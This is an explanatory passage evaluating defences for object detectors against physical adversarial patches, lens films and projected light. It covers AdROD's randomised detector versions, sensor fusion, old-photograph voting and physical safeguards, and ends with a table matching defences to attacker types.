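In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence substantially bypassed most of the defences tested. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD, which also removes patches, stayed fairly robust. The paper attributes PAD's robustness to its reliance on properties that patches need to work, so that suppressing them weakens the patch. Such properties are a better basis for a defence than a texture the attacker can remove without weakening the patch.

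### AdROD: a detector that keeps changing

An attacker usually needs a fixed detector to design a patch. AdROD prevents this by generating new versions of the detector for every frame. A small network turns random numbers into changes to the detector's parameters. The same numbers determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block, and each version learns in training to process images shuffled in its own way. A patch that fools one version is then less likely to fool the others.

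AdROD-I, the mode that is always on, runs ten versions on each frame. It keeps every object that a version detects with at least 50% confidence, and the ten less certain candidates on which the versions disagree most. Disagreement is a useful sign because a patch tends to suppress an object in some versions but not in others. AdROD-I then merges these detections with the original detector's.

AdROD-II saves computing time by running only the original detector and a tracker. If a tracked object disappears suddenly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates new versions one at a time until it finds the object again.

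Wu and colleagues tested both modes with a printed patch on a real stop sign, filmed from a vehicle approaching from 20 metres. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres, but hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Averaged over the distances, it succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

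AdROD did less well in a second test, run by the organisers of a vehicle security challenge with a different camera at 20 km/h. Two printed patches succeeded in 75.9% and 71.9% of frames without a defence, in 31.0% and 21.9% with AdROD-I, and in about 34% each with AdROD-II. These percentages match counts out of 29 and 32 frames. At 10 frames a second, that many frames cover 16 to 18 metres of driving, so each patch may have been tested on only one approach. The two tests differ enough that a buyer shouldn't rely on the 2.5%.

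The attackers in those tests designed their patches on the original detector. Wu and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew everything except the random numbers in use at the time. The most successful of these patches worked in 25.7% of frames, compared with 19.5% for an attacker who knew only the original detector. But one fully informed attacker, who optimised each patch against ten simulated versions, succeeded in only 16.9%. This is a hardness inversion, so the search was probably incomplete, and a better one might well exceed 25.7%. These patches were also digital, so it is unknown how well printed ones would work.

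On clean pictures, 64.6% of the objects AdROD-I reported were correct, compared with 66.6% for the original detector, so it produces slightly more false detections. Wu and colleagues do not report how often AdROD-II switches on during ordinary driving, which would be the more relevant figure for that version. A false activation wastes computing time and can end in a warning that the defence has failed.

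AdROD-I ran at 5.4 frames a second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, compared with 66.9 for the undefended detector. AdROD-II ran at 68.7 frames a second while inactive and averaged 13.9 under attack. In a simulator, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed a stop, and it missed more stops when the detector ran at 5 to 10 frames a second.

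AdROD-II can't react to an object it never detected. If a patch hides a sign from the detector the whole time it is in view, no track exists to disappear. Neither mode is designed to reject fake signs.

### Evidence the attacker can't change

A system can also compare the current picture with something outside the attacker's control, such as earlier frames, a second camera, another kind of sensor or an old photograph of the same place.

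**Using earlier frames** helps when the attack works only at some distances, because a tracker can retain a sign it detected earlier. It doesn't help against a film on the lens, which affects every frame, and the tracker can also retain a fake sign after detecting it once.

**A second camera** helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Two cameras a metre apart on a car see a sign 20 metres away from angles that differ by less than 3 degrees, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool the other if both use the same network. If each camera misses the sign in 40% of trials, both miss it in 16% if their errors are independent, and in 40% if they always fail together. A camera in another vehicle, or one with a different network, is more likely to make different errors.

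**Another kind of sensor** may be unaffected by a printed pattern. A LiDAR can confirm that a board stands beside the road, but it can't normally read the word "STOP" on it. The attacks with mirrors and tape showed that LiDAR also has weaknesses, and one attacker may be able to interfere with both sensors.

The rule for combining two sensors matters as much as the sensors. Suppose an attack on each sensor succeeds 30% of the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding an obstacle succeeds 9% of the time, and making the car brake for nothing succeeds 51% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the two figures swap. The designer has to decide which error is worse before choosing the rule.

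*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim and Szefer, 2024) uses the car's position to look up **old Street View photographs** of the same sign, which someone casting a shadow on the sign today can't change. A classifier labels the old photographs and the current one, and the system accepts the majority label.

The paper tests the idea on five American signs, with three old pictures of each. Shadows added digitally to the current pictures made the classifier misread all five signs, with 78% to 94% confidence. The classifier read every old picture correctly. The paper claims that the defence is 100% effective, but five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and the test included no real shadows.

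The vote also fails when the road authority changes a sign. If a limit drops from 50 to 30, three old pictures outvote the new one and the car keeps driving at 50. Temporary signs at roadworks have no earlier pictures, and a sticker that stays up long enough may appear in the next set of photographs. The method also relies on the car knowing where it is, so Etim and Szefer assume that the attacker can't interfere with GPS. It would be safer to treat a disagreement as a warning and obey the lower limit until a newer picture confirms which limit is right. The car would then drive more slowly than it needs to wherever a limit has recently gone up.

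### Limiting what the attacker can reach

Physical measures can remove control from the attacker that software would otherwise have to work around. At a door with face recognition, the operator can limit the number of attempts. For the earlier attacker with a 16% chance per attempt, allowing three attempts instead of ten would cut the overall chance of success from 83% to 41%.

Strong lighting can make a projected attack much fainter. In the earlier example of a 500-lux projector in a dim room, adding a 3,000-lux lamp would cut the contrast from 6 to about 1.16. Such lighting is practical at a kiosk but not along a road. A hood over a camera can block light from the side, but not a laser aimed at the lens from within the camera's view.

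To detect films and scratches on the lens, an operator can photograph a known test card through it and compare the result with a reference picture. The inspection should include a bright lamp at several positions, because a scratch may have no visible effect without one. A locked housing and a high mounting make the lens harder to reach. These measures follow from how the attacks work, but the operator would have to measure their success rates on site.

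### Matching defences to attackers

In the next table, **P** marks an entry supported by a test with a printed pattern, and **D** marks one supported by digital or simulated tests. Unmarked entries are based on reasoning alone. The marks show the kind of evidence, not its strength.

| Defence | Stages the capture | Controls a surface | Adds an object | Controls the light | Reaches the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
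| Certified masking | Small patches only | One small sticker (D) | One small object (D) | No guarantee | Tiny marks only |
| Adversarial training | Patterns like those in training | Objects and patterns like those in training (P) | Weaker on new objects (D) | Worse than AdROD on faint overlays (D) | Only if trained for it |
| Patch removal | Attacker can try other textures | Depends on texture and shape (D) | Depends on texture and shape (D) | Worse than AdROD on faint overlays (D) | Unlikely to help |
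| AdROD | Attacker can retry until lucky | Helps (P) | Helps (D) | Helps with faint overlays (D) | Unknown |
| Earlier frames | Little help if the pattern stays in view | Help unless misses last too long (D) | Help if the object works only at some distances | Attacker may time the light | No help against a film |
| Second camera or sensor | Helps if the attacker prepared for only one | Helps if errors differ | Helps if errors differ | Helps if the light affects only one | Helps if the attacker can't reach both |
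| Old photographs | No help with faces | Permanent signs only | Permanent signs only | Shadows on permanent signs (D) | Permanent signs only |
| Physical measures | Limit attempts, fix the light | Inspect and clean signs | Keep sight lines clear | Hoods and strong lamps | Locks, height, lens checks |

For a roadside camera that has to record every passing vehicle, the most likely attacker is a driver who wraps a whole car in a pattern, as in the Toyota test, and chooses how to drive past. The operator controls the camera's position, its software and anything else installed at the site.

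Certified masking is a poor choice here because no small mask can cover a wrap. AdROD-II is also unsuitable, because if the wrap works as soon as the car comes into view, the car is never tracked and there is no track to lose. AdROD-I is a better candidate. In the digital tests it cut the success rate of patches on cars from 91.3% to 24.7%, but those patches covered only part of the car. At 5.4 frames a second, it would also process only about eight frames while a car crosses 20 metres of road at 50 km/h.

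The operator should first add a sensor that doesn't depend on vehicles' paint to detect them, such as a wire loop under the road that responds to metal. If the loop registers a vehicle and the camera's software doesn't, the system saves the video for a person to check. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass each day and the software misses 0.5% of ordinary ones. A reviewer would then check about 50 clips a day, plus any caused by loop errors, and a wrapped car would be among them. The driver can try to avoid the loop by driving between lanes, so the loop has to cover the full width of the road.

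Someone might also put a film on the lens. The background in a fixed camera's view hardly changes, so software can compare it each day with a reference picture taken in similar light, and a technician can inspect the lens if the two differ. The operator can then test AdROD-I or a second camera on fully wrapped cars, and buy one only if it catches any that the loop and the reviewer miss.
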